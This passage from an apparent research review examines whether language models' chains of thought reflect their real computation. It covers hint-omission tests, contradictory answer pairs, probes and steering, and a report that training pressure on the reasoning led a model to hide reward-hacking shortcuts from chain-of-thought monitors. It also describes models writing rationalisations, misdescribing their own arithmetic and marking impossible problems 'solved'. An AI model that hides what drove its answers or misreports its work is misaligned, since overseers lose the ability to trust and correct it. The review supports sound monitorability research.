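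Rot-13 is also the most favourable cipher for such an experiment. Guo, Sleight and Roger (2026), in *All Code, No Thought*, found that models reason more accurately in ciphers that are more common in training text, much as GPT-4 decoded rot-13 better than rot-12. A model writing in a rare cipher might have the same English words in its middle layers but fail to encode them, or it might never reach the right words. Fang and Marks tested only one cipher, so their result can't distinguish these cases. They expect that a model that developed its own code through reinforcement learning could also have internal representations further from English.

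## Hidden hints and early decisions on ordinary questions

When GPT-4's cipher chains spelled one word and its answers gave another, anyone could find the mismatch by joining the letters. Ordinary questions rarely allow this check. A chain about a medical question or a river's location usually leads to the answer the model gives, and it might read the same if the model had reached that answer another way. Researchers therefore change something in the question and check whether the chain accounts for the new answer, or they examine the model's activations before it writes anything.

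### A hint in the prompt

Anthropic changed the question in a 2025 experiment on two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. The procedure follows a design that Turpin and colleagues used in 2023:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question and picks, say, D.
2. The researchers ask again, with a hint in the prompt that points to C.
3. If the model now picks C, the hint has probably changed its answer.
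4. The researchers check whether the chain mentions the hint.

Some hints were fairly neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option, or made-up metadata containing the answer. Others told the model that it had gained unauthorized access to the system, gave it the answer, and left it to decide whether to use the information.

If a model picks the hinted answer, C, both with and without the hint, we learn little from its failure to mention the hint, because the hint may have made no difference. We learn much more if the model switches from D to C when given the hint. A few such switches could be chance, since models don't always answer the same way twice, but Anthropic checked that the models used the hints before counting how often they mentioned them.

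Averaged over all types of hint, Claude mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and R1 39 percent. In the group that included the unauthorized-access hints, Claude mentioned the hint 41 percent of the time and R1 19 percent. Chains that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

Anthropic also used reinforcement learning to reward a model for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The model learned to do this in over 99 percent of cases, but in most test settings it mentioned the hint less than 2 percent of the time. In Anthropic's illustration, the model is asked which of four things increases the risk of cancer, and a hint points to fish. The model writes a long explanation arguing that fish is correct and never mentions the hint.

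That chain would badly mislead a reader about why the model chose fish. It's less clear what the mention rates show about computation. The hint stays in the prompt, where the model can use it at every token, so the model doesn't need to copy it into the chain. When GPT-4 decoded a word at a rare shift, it had no comparable source for the letters and had to write them down. Anthropic acknowledges that its quiz questions were not hard enough to require a chain, and that on harder tasks a model may be unable to avoid mentioning its true reasoning.

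### The same question both ways round

Users don't normally include the answer in their questions. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for a similar problem without adding hints. They asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X.

One pair of questions compared the Ajay River, in India, with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. The same reasoning gives yes when the question is reversed, but the model still answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In the printed example, its stated reason was that "south of" isn't meaningful for places on different continents.

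Arcuschin and colleagues built 4,834 such pairs about places, films, books and other things with known properties. They collected ten answers to each question from 15 models, and counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to all questions of that type leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 percent.
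- The question it did worse on was one where that lean favoured the wrong answer.

GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49 percent of pairs, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku at 7.42 percent. DeepSeek R1 had a rate of 0.37 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when allowed to reason for up to 1,024 tokens, had a rate of 0.04 percent, or two pairs.

Gemini reached the wrong answer about the river by changing its argument, but the models often changed the facts instead, for example by giving the same film different release dates in the two chains. Longer reasoning didn't always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate rose slightly when its reasoning limit went up from 1,024 tokens to 64,000. On some questions, it declined to answer for lack of information under the lower limit but invented reasons for a yes or a no under the higher one.

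In some of these pairs, the chain might accurately record the model's reasoning. A question that starts with the river could lead the model to recall different facts from one that starts with the salt flat, and the model would then reason from those facts. Arcuschin and colleagues think rationalisation is more likely, in part because they could partially detect the lean towards yes or no in the activations before the chain began. But they say they haven't definitively established the direction of causation.

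### Why the two rates are so far apart

Two models took both tests, and the results look as though they came from different models:

| Model | Hint not mentioned, among answers that used it | Contradictory pairs, among all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 75% | 0.04% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 61% | 0.37% |

Much of the gap comes from the rates having different denominators. Suppose a model receives 1,000 questions with hints, changes its answer to the hinted one on 100 of them, and mentions the hint in 25 of those chains. The hint test counts only those 100 questions, so the rate of chains that don't mention the hint is 75 percent. Those 75 chains would be 7.5 percent of all the questions. Arcuschin and colleagues divide by all the pairs, including the many on which a model knows the answer.

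The hints are also a much stronger influence, since the researchers chose them to change answers. A model's natural lean towards yes or no is usually slight and rarely matters when the model has the facts. The reversed questions detect only large effects. If a lean towards no spoiled three answers out of ten on one question and none on the other, the pair would still pass.

The 75 percent figure measures how often a model leaves out an influence that researchers planted. The 0.04 percent figure measures how often an ordinary question leads a model to contradict itself badly. Neither is the share of chains that are false. A model that never contradicted itself this way could still write chains that misdescribe how it works. Arcuschin and colleagues likewise call consistent behaviour a necessary but not sufficient condition for faithful reasoning.

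### Reading the answer before the chain begins

Both tests infer what happened inside the model from what it wrote. A more direct method is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect one piece of information, such as whether the model will answer yes or no.

One way to build a probe is to run the model on several hundred questions, save the activations at the last token before each chain, and sort them by the answer the model eventually gave. Then

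w = (average activations before a "yes") - (average activations before a "no")

The list of numbers *w* is the direction from the average "no" activations to the average "yes" activations. On a new question, the probe measures how closely the activations point in that direction. For example, suppose each token had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for yes and (1, 1) for no. Then *w* would be (2, 0), and a large first number would suggest a yes.

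Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, built such probes for five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. They scored each probe by taking one question that ended in yes and one that ended in no, and asking how often the probe ranked the two correctly. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B:

| Task | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain | Probe score before the chain |
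|---|---|---|---|
| Spot an anachronism | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judge whether behaviour is acceptable | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judge whether a sports sentence is plausible | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Judge whether a conclusion follows | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

On the first two tasks, the probe could predict the model's answer almost perfectly before the model began writing, and the chain did not improve accuracy. On logical deduction, the chain raised accuracy by 24 points, and the probe predicted the answer least well. The other four models also had their lowest probe scores on logical deduction, between 0.69 and 0.78. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models work out the answers to logical deduction questions during the chain.

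Qwen 2.5 7B spotted anachronisms 75 percent of the time without a chain of thought and 87 percent with one, even though the probe had predicted its answers almost without error. The model may have had the information at the start but used it better when it wrote out its reasoning. The solved examples in the two prompts also differed, with reasoning in one and only answers in the other.

A probe can also score high by detecting something in the question rather than a decision. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, that had to decide whether to call a tool, such as a function that looks up the weather. Probes predicted the decision before the chain of thought began, with a score above 0.9 for both models on two sets of questions and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. But some prompts in one set may list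 no tools. A probe that detected the empty list would predict "no tool call" very well, whether or not the model had decided anything.

The probes' accuracy in that experiment dipped after the models had written about 5 percent of the chain and was nearly perfect again by the end. The decision detected at the start matched the one at the end over 80 percent of the time, so the detected decision changed in a sizeable minority of cases.

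### Pushing the decision the other way

To find out whether a direction matters to the model, researchers can change the activations and see what the model does. This is called steering. They add the direction at some layer while the model runs:

new activations = old activations + α × w

The number α sets how strongly they push towards yes, and a negative α pushes towards no. In the two-number example, adding (2, 0) to a typical "no" of (1, 1) gives (3, 1), a typical "yes".

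Esakkiraja and colleagues report that steering flipped between 7 and 79 percent of decisions, depending on the model and the question set (When2Call or BFCL). The table shows the rates for the strongest steering they tried, each based on 100 examples.

| Model | Questions | Dropped a tool call | Added a tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
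| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Directions taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none of the decisions, so the effect depended on which direction was used and not just on disturbing the model.

When a decision flipped, the model often wrote a chain that justified the new choice. In one example, a user asks Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", and the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, the model writes that it can't play music. With steering, it writes that the tool only changes the volume, raises the possibility that the user wants the song, and then concludes that "the correct action is to set the volume to 100."

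Cox and colleagues saw similar behavior in Gemma and Qwen. When they steered a model towards answering yes, one chain supported that answer with the false claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Other chains contained only true facts but ended in a conclusion that didn't follow from them. These resemble the cases where GPT-4 produced the correct letters and then a wrong word.

These experiments are good evidence that a model can write a persuasive case for a choice it did not reach through that reasoning, but weaker evidence that it normally chooses before the chain of thought begins. In both studies, the researchers found the direction in activations from before the chain but kept adding it while the model wrote. This could have changed the reasoning itself, sentence by sentence, rather than a decision the model had already made.

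At its strongest setting, steering added a tool call in 62 percent of the When2Call examples when Qwen3-4B wrote a chain, but in only 29 percent when it answered directly. This suggests that the chain does more than comment on a settled decision, since a commentary shouldn't make the decision easier to change. Steering probably has more effect with a chain because each sentence written under steering becomes input for the next, so a small push builds up.

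Steering can also simply damage a model. Cox and colleagues compared their probe's direction with random directions of the same size. At high strength, the random directions flipped up to about half the answers, as one would expect if the damaged model were guessing between two options. The probe's direction flipped more, especially in the larger models. In a reasoning model, both the probe's direction and the random ones flipped few answers.

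### Answers that settle early

A simpler way to find out when a model reaches its answer is to interrupt it. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, 2026) stopped Qwen3 models after each sentence of the chain and made them answer immediately. Their method is basically the one Lanham and colleagues used in 2023, applied to reasoning models with much longer chains.

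The result is a sequence of answers, one for each stopping point. Suppose it runs C, C, B, C, D, D, D, D. The change to B doesn't last, and the final switch is from C to D. Nothing the model writes after the first D changes the answer.

Averaged over all the tasks, Qwen3-4B's answer changed at some point in only 32 percent of questions. After the last switch, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. How often the answer changed varied a lot by task. About half of the multiple-choice questions had no switch, and when the model had to choose a tool, it hardly ever changed its choice.

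Datta and colleagues describe much of the later text as explaining a decision the model has already made. They also tried stopping the chain early, using simple rules and a probe to judge when the answer had settled. This used about 500 fewer tokens per question and lowered accuracy by 2 percent.

That small loss matters because the later steps can affect the answer, even though they turn out to be unnecessary for most questions. When the model first reached D, it couldn't know that D would be its last answer. If it uses 760 tokens to check a result and finds no error, the answer stays the same, but the check could have changed it.

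Cox and colleagues' results show that the chain can still change an answer the model settled on early. When they replaced the chain with an ellipsis, at most 20 percent of answers changed for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models usually didn't need the chain to answer. When they replaced it with a chain containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer, more than half of the answers on the anachronism task changed in every model, even though the early probes were nearly perfect on that task.

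Forced answers also measure something slightly different from decisions, because a model may be able to finish a calculation internally once it has written out the hard part. If someone interrupts it after it writes "23 - 20 = 3", it can add the remaining 6 without writing the sum. The forced answer will be 9, although the model hadn't yet worked that out when it was interrupted.

In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) examined more than a million chains from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models that they trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles. Another language model judged that only about 6.3 percent of the chains contained a real change of approach partway through. These chains were usually less accurate than the rest.

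Models are more likely to change approach on problems that are going badly, so the lower accuracy doesn't show that changing approach does harm. The researchers also had models try again with an added sentence telling them to reconsider. This improved accuracy when the models had been uncertain the first time, by 8.4 percentage points on a set of 500 mathematics problems. Further reasoning could therefore help these small models, but they rarely made good use of it without a prompt.

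### A decision that forms during the chain

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) found nearly the opposite of an early decision. The paper tested Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without a chain of thought. The model had to follow a conversation between several people and decide at each point whether an assistant should stay silent or step in, for example to correct a wrong fact.

Before the chain of thought began, a probe on the model's activations predicted its decision with a score of 0.664. A classifier given only the text of the conversation scored 0.631, so the activations contained little more about the decision than the conversation did. The probe's score stayed close to the text-only level for most of the chain, then rose sharply to 0.976 at the end.

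For comparison, Mendi and Bent trained a version of the same model to decide without writing anything. A probe on that version scored 0.997 at the end of the prompt. So the method can detect an early decision when there is one, and a model of the same size can decide early if trained to.

The original model also did very badly without its chain of thought. It intervened at almost every opportunity, including 98.9 percent of the moments when it should have stayed silent, compared with 23.2 percent when it reasoned first.

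If removing the chain changes a model's decision, that alone doesn't show that the content of the reasoning mattered, because removing it also puts the model into an unfamiliar mode. Mendi and Bent found that cutting the chain short changed many decisions, and that replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning moved decisions back towards those the model made with the full chain. They call the effect of the content modest but reliable, and conclude that the reasoning contributes to the decision but doesn't fully determine it.

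By the end of the chain, the model has usually written which way it is leaning, so their probe at that point may just pick this up from the text. The low score before the chain is therefore more informative, although a simple probe can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form. The full set of probe results also comes from one model and one set of invented conversations.

Mendi and Bent's comparison with a text-only classifier helps interpret the other studies. Stepping in was right at only about 13 percent of the decision points, so a classifier that always predicted silence would be right about 87 percent of the time without using its input. An early probe is evidence of an early decision only if it predicts the decision more accurately than one could from the question alone.

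### Does difficulty decide?

Easy questions seem to explain much of the disagreement. Gemma 2 9B could already spot most anachronisms without a chain of thought, and its answer was readable at the start. It needed the chain for logical deduction, where its answer was less readable. Without a chain, Qwen3-8B couldn't sensibly decide when to speak, and its decision appeared late. Lanham and colleagues' model also relied on its chain much more for algebra than for school science.

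Anthropic found that models mentioned hints less often on harder questions, the opposite of what we would expect if difficulty forced a model to show its real reasoning. The hint itself may explain this. It gives the model the answer without any of the work, so a hard question is only hard if the model ignores the hint. Whether a model shows its real reasoning seems to depend on whether it has another way to get the answer. GPT-4 had another way for rot-13 but apparently not for shift 4, although it had to decode seven letters in both.

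Anthropic also tested whether training Claude to rely more on its chain for difficult mathematics and coding problems would make it mention the hint more often. The share of chains that mentioned the hint rose at first, by 63 percent of its starting value on one set of questions and 41 percent on another, then levelled off at 28 and 20 percent respectively. Learning to use a chain for hard problems evidently didn't teach the model to report everything that influenced its answers to easier ones.

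A model can also settle on an answer early without writing a misleading chain. Someone who knows at once that a bat is a mammal can still give the true reasons afterwards. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that models with a strong initial belief mostly gave the same answer with and without a chain, while unfaithful chains were more common when the initial belief was weak. Lanham and colleagues noted in 2023 that reasoning written after the conclusion can be faithful, and that reasoning written before it can be unfaithful.

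### Adding one way and explaining another

Even when a model does compute its answer, it may describe a different method. In 2025, Anthropic researchers used circuit tracing, which follows how features inside a model influence one another, to examine how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel routes. One approximated the sum, and the other computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together these gave 95.

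When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. That is a correct way to add the numbers, but the tracing showed no such procedure in the computation that produced the sum. Claude's explanation followed a familiar pattern from its training text, which contains countless explanations of carrying and presumably none of how Claude itself adds.

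Claude gave this explanation after the answer, so it couldn't have helped produce the answer. If Claude had begun by writing "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1", it could have used those numbers in the next step, and the schoolbook method might then have produced the answer. The example is therefore more a warning about asking models to explain themselves afterwards than about chains that come before an answer. It also shows that a model can give a false account of its own working without hiding anything.

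### Training pressure on the written reasoning

Training can unintentionally make chains less informative. Reasoning models sometimes earn a reward through a shortcut, such as code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Developers penalize this, but if the penalty also applies to the chain, the model can avoid it by no longer writing about the shortcut.

In its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google analysed a small existing training run, not part of any released model, to estimate what happens when training acts on the written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the main results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the chains, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from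 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

Someone monitoring only the chains would have concluded that the problem was shrinking while it grew. Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reward process no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop.

The three measures are not fully consistent. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26 percent and the model still mentioned 63.6 percent of them, the number it mentioned would have fallen by only about 10 percent, far less than the drop in shortcut-related words. The model may have mentioned many shortcuts more briefly or in different words, or the signs in the solutions may not measure the number of shortcuts accurately. Either way, at the end of the run the model still mentioned most of the shortcuts it took.

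Developers can also put such pressure on a chain of thought by accident. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic trained against the chain of thought in about 8 percent of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes, and this was at least the company's second such incident.

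## What a result on ciphers can show about reasoning in general

A result on one task can refute a claim about all reasoning, but it can't establish one. GPT-4 decoded rare shifts far better when it wrote out the letters, so models don't only recall familiar answers. It also did better when the answer was a likely word, so a chain of thought doesn't always carry out a rule exactly. It is harder to get from these results to a positive claim, such as "models reason by a noisy procedure that leans towards familiar and likely answers". That step requires several assumptions:

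- The pattern of errors identifies the process that produced them.
- The errors don't come from something peculiar to letters.
- Other tasks and other models are similar enough.
- What a model does on a task reflects what it is able to do.

The first is doubtful because different processes can produce the same scores. For example, GPT-4's lower accuracy at larger shifts could come from either counting along the alphabet or recalling letter pairs. High scores are also ambiguous. Quanta Magazine describes a study by Mitchell's group in which reasoning models did very well on visual analogy puzzles by using "surface-level 'shortcuts'".

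### Letters inside tokens

A model reads "mariner" as two tokens, so to work with its letters it must have learned during training which letters each token contains. Some failures on ciphers could therefore be failures of spelling, which would tell us little about how models reason about medicine or law.

Prabhakar and colleagues used only target words with exactly two tokens, but tokenization could still affect the results. They didn't match the coded versions for token count, and some, such as "znevare" for "mariner" at shift 13, may split into more than two tokens. Some tokens are also rarer than others. Unlikely words such as "xcbrouw" and "jsxrouw" combine a three-letter token with the four-letter token "rouw", which was probably rare in GPT-4's training data. Some of GPT-4's errors on these words could come from having learned the spelling of such tokens poorly.

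Once GPT-4 starts its chain, though, it works with single letters. Tokenization can cause errors when the model splits the coded word into letters, where it rarely made mistakes, and when it joins the decoded letters into a word, where it made many. Tokenization may well explain some of the wrong final words, but it does not explain the jump in accuracy from shift 12 to shift 13 well, since the coded text is gibberish at both.

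The bias towards likely answers also appears in tasks that involve no spelling. Mitchell's *The LLM Reasoning Debate Heats Up* (2024) describes an experiment by McCoy and colleagues in which GPT-4 had to reverse the order of a list of words. It succeeded 97 percent of the time when the result was a coherent sentence and 53 percent when it wasn't.

### From one task to others

Mitchell called the cipher results intriguing but pointed out that they covered a single task, which Prabhakar and colleagues also acknowledge. The control that ciphers give researchers also makes them unusual, so generalizing from them is riskier.

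With more natural problems, it is harder to tell why a model does well or badly. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) tested nine models on puzzles that people had written and posted over many years. All nine did worse on the newest puzzles than on those from 2020 or earlier. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.7 percent on the older puzzles and 60.7 percent on the newest, and Grok 4.7 scored 56.5 and 32.0 percent. The models may have seen the older puzzles in training, or the newer ones may be harder. Lack of exposure to the newer puzzles can't explain the drop for these two models, whose training data extends to June 2026, but both explanations remain possible for most of the others.

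Researchers can also alter familiar problems. Mitchell discusses a 2024 study in which a group at Apple changed the names and numbers in GSM8K's school mathematics problems. Every model they tested did worse, though the drop was minimal for the best ones, such as GPT-4o. Adding irrelevant information lowered performance more.

So models of that period depended on surface features in other tasks, but the size of the effect varied with the model and the task. We can't use GPT-4's scores on likely and unlikely words to estimate how much the likelihood of an answer matters in a medical question.

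### Having a method without using it

GPT-4's near-perfect score on the number task shows that it could apply the cipher's formula, even though it didn't do so reliably with letters.

*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (Yang and Wang, 2026) reports a similar gap in recent models. Twelve models were given engineering problems about steel beams and spinning disks, some of which specified a load or speed beyond what the beam or disk could bear. In one problem the load factor was 2.211, but the beam collapses at about 1.701. Claude Opus 5 wrote that the load was beyond the collapse point. It then gave a value for the bending moment left in the beam after unloading, though no valid value exists, and marked the problem "solved".

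In its full answers, Opus 5 rejected only 1 of 20 impossible beams, although it calculated the limit precisely in all ten questions that asked about it separately. On a new set of problems, Yang and Wang asked only whether the load or speed was feasible. Opus 5 then rejected every impossible design, including designs it had accepted in full answers, and didn't reject any possible ones.

The answer format may have contributed, because one label had to cover four quantities, three of which still had valid values. Even so, Opus 5 could judge feasibility but often didn't act on its judgment, much as GPT-4 sometimes wrote the right letters and then the wrong word. The newer Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol rejected every impossible beam and disk in the main tests.

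### Human reasoners and familiar content

People also reason better about some subjects than others. Many people accept the argument "All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers" because the conclusion is true, even though it doesn't follow from the premises. The mistake is obvious in "All cats need water. Dogs need water. So dogs are cats," which has the same form. Psychologists call this a content effect. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) reported that models have it too, in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*.

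Content influences people too, so if that influence ruled out reasoning in models, it would also rule it out in people. But people can often correct for it. Someone who knows how a shift cipher works can slow down, check each letter and write "xcbrouw" even though it looks wrong. Mitchell suspected that irrelevant details in mathematics problems would mislead many people too, but that people, perhaps unlike models, can overcome such biases by thinking carefully. The Apple group hadn't tested people on its altered problems, and Prabhakar and colleagues didn't test people on ciphers.

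Some cognitive scientists have likened the number of tokens a model writes to the effort a person spends on a problem. Kambhampati and colleagues cite a 2025 study that makes this comparison and two replies that dispute it. Their own group trained a transformer on complicated mazes and then gave it a grid with no walls. The path was trivial to find, but the transformer often wrote extremely long traces, sometimes until it ran out of space. A long chain can therefore mean that a problem is unfamiliar rather than hard. This may also be why o1 wrote more tokens for rot-12 than for rot-13.

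### Retrieval, computation or a mixture

Prabhakar and colleagues hold that models memorize, favour likely text and do noisy reasoning at the same time. The main argument for this middle view is that none of the three alone fits GPT-4's results.

Kambhampati places models closer to pattern matching. In an interview with Quanta Magazine, Kambhampati described what they do as "approximate retrieval" from their training text. On this view the chain of thought fills the context with words that make a suitable answer more likely, as a person might mumble related words to jog their memory. The group's position paper, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, expresses a similar idea as an inequality:

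P(correct answer | task + added text) > P(correct answer | task)

The added text doesn't have to mean anything to a human reader, which would explain how a model trained on irrelevant traces can still do well. Kambhampati and colleagues also found that DeepSeek R1's long, meandering traces were the most useful for training other models, but people rated them the hardest to interpret. In another of their experiments, people who saw a model's reasoning became more willing to accept its answers, including wrong ones.

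These are strong reasons not to trust an answer just because its chain reads well. They are weaker evidence about whether the chain carries out a computation, because the inequality also holds when it does. In the cafeteria problem, "23 - 20 = 3" makes the correct answer more likely because the next sum depends on the 3. Kambhampati and colleagues call their idea speculative, and their main claim is fairly modest. They say the tokens *needn't* have a meaning that users can interpret, and they leave aside how the tokens help the model.

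Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that, given how language models are trained, describing the steps should be much harder for them than guessing the solution. Ciphers are a counterexample. At most shifts, GPT-4 hardly ever guessed the word correctly, but it often got the word right when it wrote out the letters one by one.

Mitchell's three points, that chains of thought raise accuracy, may be unfaithful and contain text that can be removed, are compatible with both real multi-step computation and pattern completion. Mitchell wants to know whether we can trust a model on problems unlike those in its training data, so it matters to her whether the model gets "the right answer for the right reason". Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, wants a system that can apply an algorithm reliably and is less interested in whether that is called reasoning. Linzen's demand is easier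 to test than Mitchell's, because researchers can give a model a procedure, make the problem larger and check whether it still gets the right result.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that Apple's well-known negative results were wrong. He said they came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onward don't have the problem.

### Apple's four puzzles

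Those results come from *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models on puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules. In the best-known one, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver has to move a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom, from one of three pegs to another. The solver moves one disk at a time and can't put a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^n - 1 moves for n disks, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the shortest solution. The other puzzles involved swapping two rows of checkers, taking pairs of people across a river, and restacking blocks.

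"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its long chain of thought, and DeepSeek R1 with the ordinary DeepSeek V3. The ordinary versions did as well or better on small puzzles, and the reasoning versions did better on medium ones. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to zero. As the reasoning models neared that point, they began to write shorter chains, although they had plenty of tokens left. Accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size even when the prompt included the full algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or the checkers puzzle.

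Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, took this as further evidence that they can't reason reliably beyond their training data, in Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*. A sudden collapse does look like the point where a memorized routine runs out. But noisy reasoning predicts one too. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

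P(whole solution correct) = p^(2^n - 1)

The table uses two invented values of *p*:

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

A model that follows the right procedure but makes one mistake per hundred moves would solve most five-disk puzzles and almost no ten-disk ones.

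A constant error rate doesn't fit everything Shojaee and colleagues found, though. Claude made its first mistake after more than 100 moves with 10 disks but before move 50 with 12. If every move were equally risky, the number of disks shouldn't affect when the first mistake comes. Claude also solved the five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but failed a river puzzle that takes only 11.

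The researchers suggest that larger river puzzles are rare on the web, which would point to the same familiarity effect as in ciphers. But the river puzzle may also be harder per move. A simple rule gives every next move in the Tower of Hanoi, while other puzzles require searching among several options. Comparing the two puzzles therefore can't separate familiarity from difficulty in the way that comparing rot-12 with rot-13 largely can.

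### Impossible crossings and unfinished answers

The best-known objections are in Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a short reply that Lawsen says Claude Opus mostly wrote. Some of the river puzzles had no solution, because a three-person boat can't get six or more pairs across under the rules, but the original study counted these cases as failures. Lawsen also argued that models cut long answers short on purpose, and quoted one that stopped listing moves "to avoid making this too long".

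When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks instead of the moves themselves, several models did very well, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. So they knew the procedure. But writing this program is a standard exercise that a model could recall, and the computer carries out all the moves, so a model could pass this test without meeting Linzen's demand.

Shojaee and colleagues responded by removing the impossible crossings and the towers with more than 12 disks. Their main finding still held, because accuracy on the river puzzle had mostly collapsed by three pairs, which is solvable. Answer length doesn't explain the failures on the tower either. At Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, the solution for eight disks takes about 2,550 of the 64,000 tokens allowed. The first mistake typically came around move 40.

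Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, retested both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so the model never had to write a long list. It still had serious trouble with about eight disks or more. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and often moved disks back and forth endlessly.

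On solvable river puzzles, Gemini reliably got as many as 100 pairs across with a boat for four. That takes almost 200 crossings, but they can all follow one routine in which two pairs cross and one pair comes back. Gemini did much worse with four or five pairs and a boat for three. So length alone wasn't an obstacle when the steps were simple and repetitive.

Apple's results are good evidence that the models of 2025 couldn't reliably carry out a known algorithm. They are much weaker evidence that the models were only completing patterns, since a system that computes each step can fail in the same way.

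### Puzzles for later models

Bubeck's reply concerns newer models, and no one seems to have published a rerun of Apple's puzzles on GPT-5.5 or anything later. The closest study is *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026), which tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and other models on nine puzzles, including the tower. Accuracy again fell abruptly beyond a certain puzzle size, often by more than 50 percent. But these models came before GPT-5.5, so the result doesn't contradict Bubeck.

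Utsho and colleagues treat an abrupt fall as a sign of pattern matching and a gradual one as a sign of real algorithmic reasoning. This is hard to reconcile with their own formula for the tower, given above, in which a constant error rate produces an abrupt fall.

Results on other puzzles suggest that such limits can change quickly. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports that in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 solved none of 200 very hard Sudokus, 200 puzzles of a Sudoku variant called Snowflake, and 200 large mazes. In October, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol solved hard Snowflake puzzles almost every time, usually in under a minute. The two sets of Snowflake puzzles were different, so the scores aren't strictly comparable.

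The ordinary Sudokus remained harder, but in many of the failures the model gave no answer. Opus 5.5 reached its token limit on 14 of 50 puzzles, and technical errors ended the two OpenAI models' runs on 6 and 11. Lawsen's warning against mistaking a practical limit for a failure of reasoning applies here too.

The newest models, then, would plausibly do much better on Apple's puzzles. That would show that the collapse wasn't a permanent limit of language models, but not how they had overcome it. Kambhampati expects the point of failure to move as models train on more examples, even if they mostly don't learn the underlying algorithm. To tell whether models had learned the algorithm or only trained on more examples, researchers would need puzzles that are both larger and less familiar, for instance with altered rules.

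### A proof without its chain

In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous question about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Some other AI systems for mathematics use separate software, such as the proof checker Lean, to check each step. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the OpenAI model relied on its own chain of thought.

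No one had solved the problem before, so the model can't have copied the solution from its training text. A proof is also a long argument whose later steps depend on earlier ones, unlike the letters of a cipher, which can be decoded separately. The proof is therefore far better evidence that models can produce long, correct and new derivations than any cipher score is.

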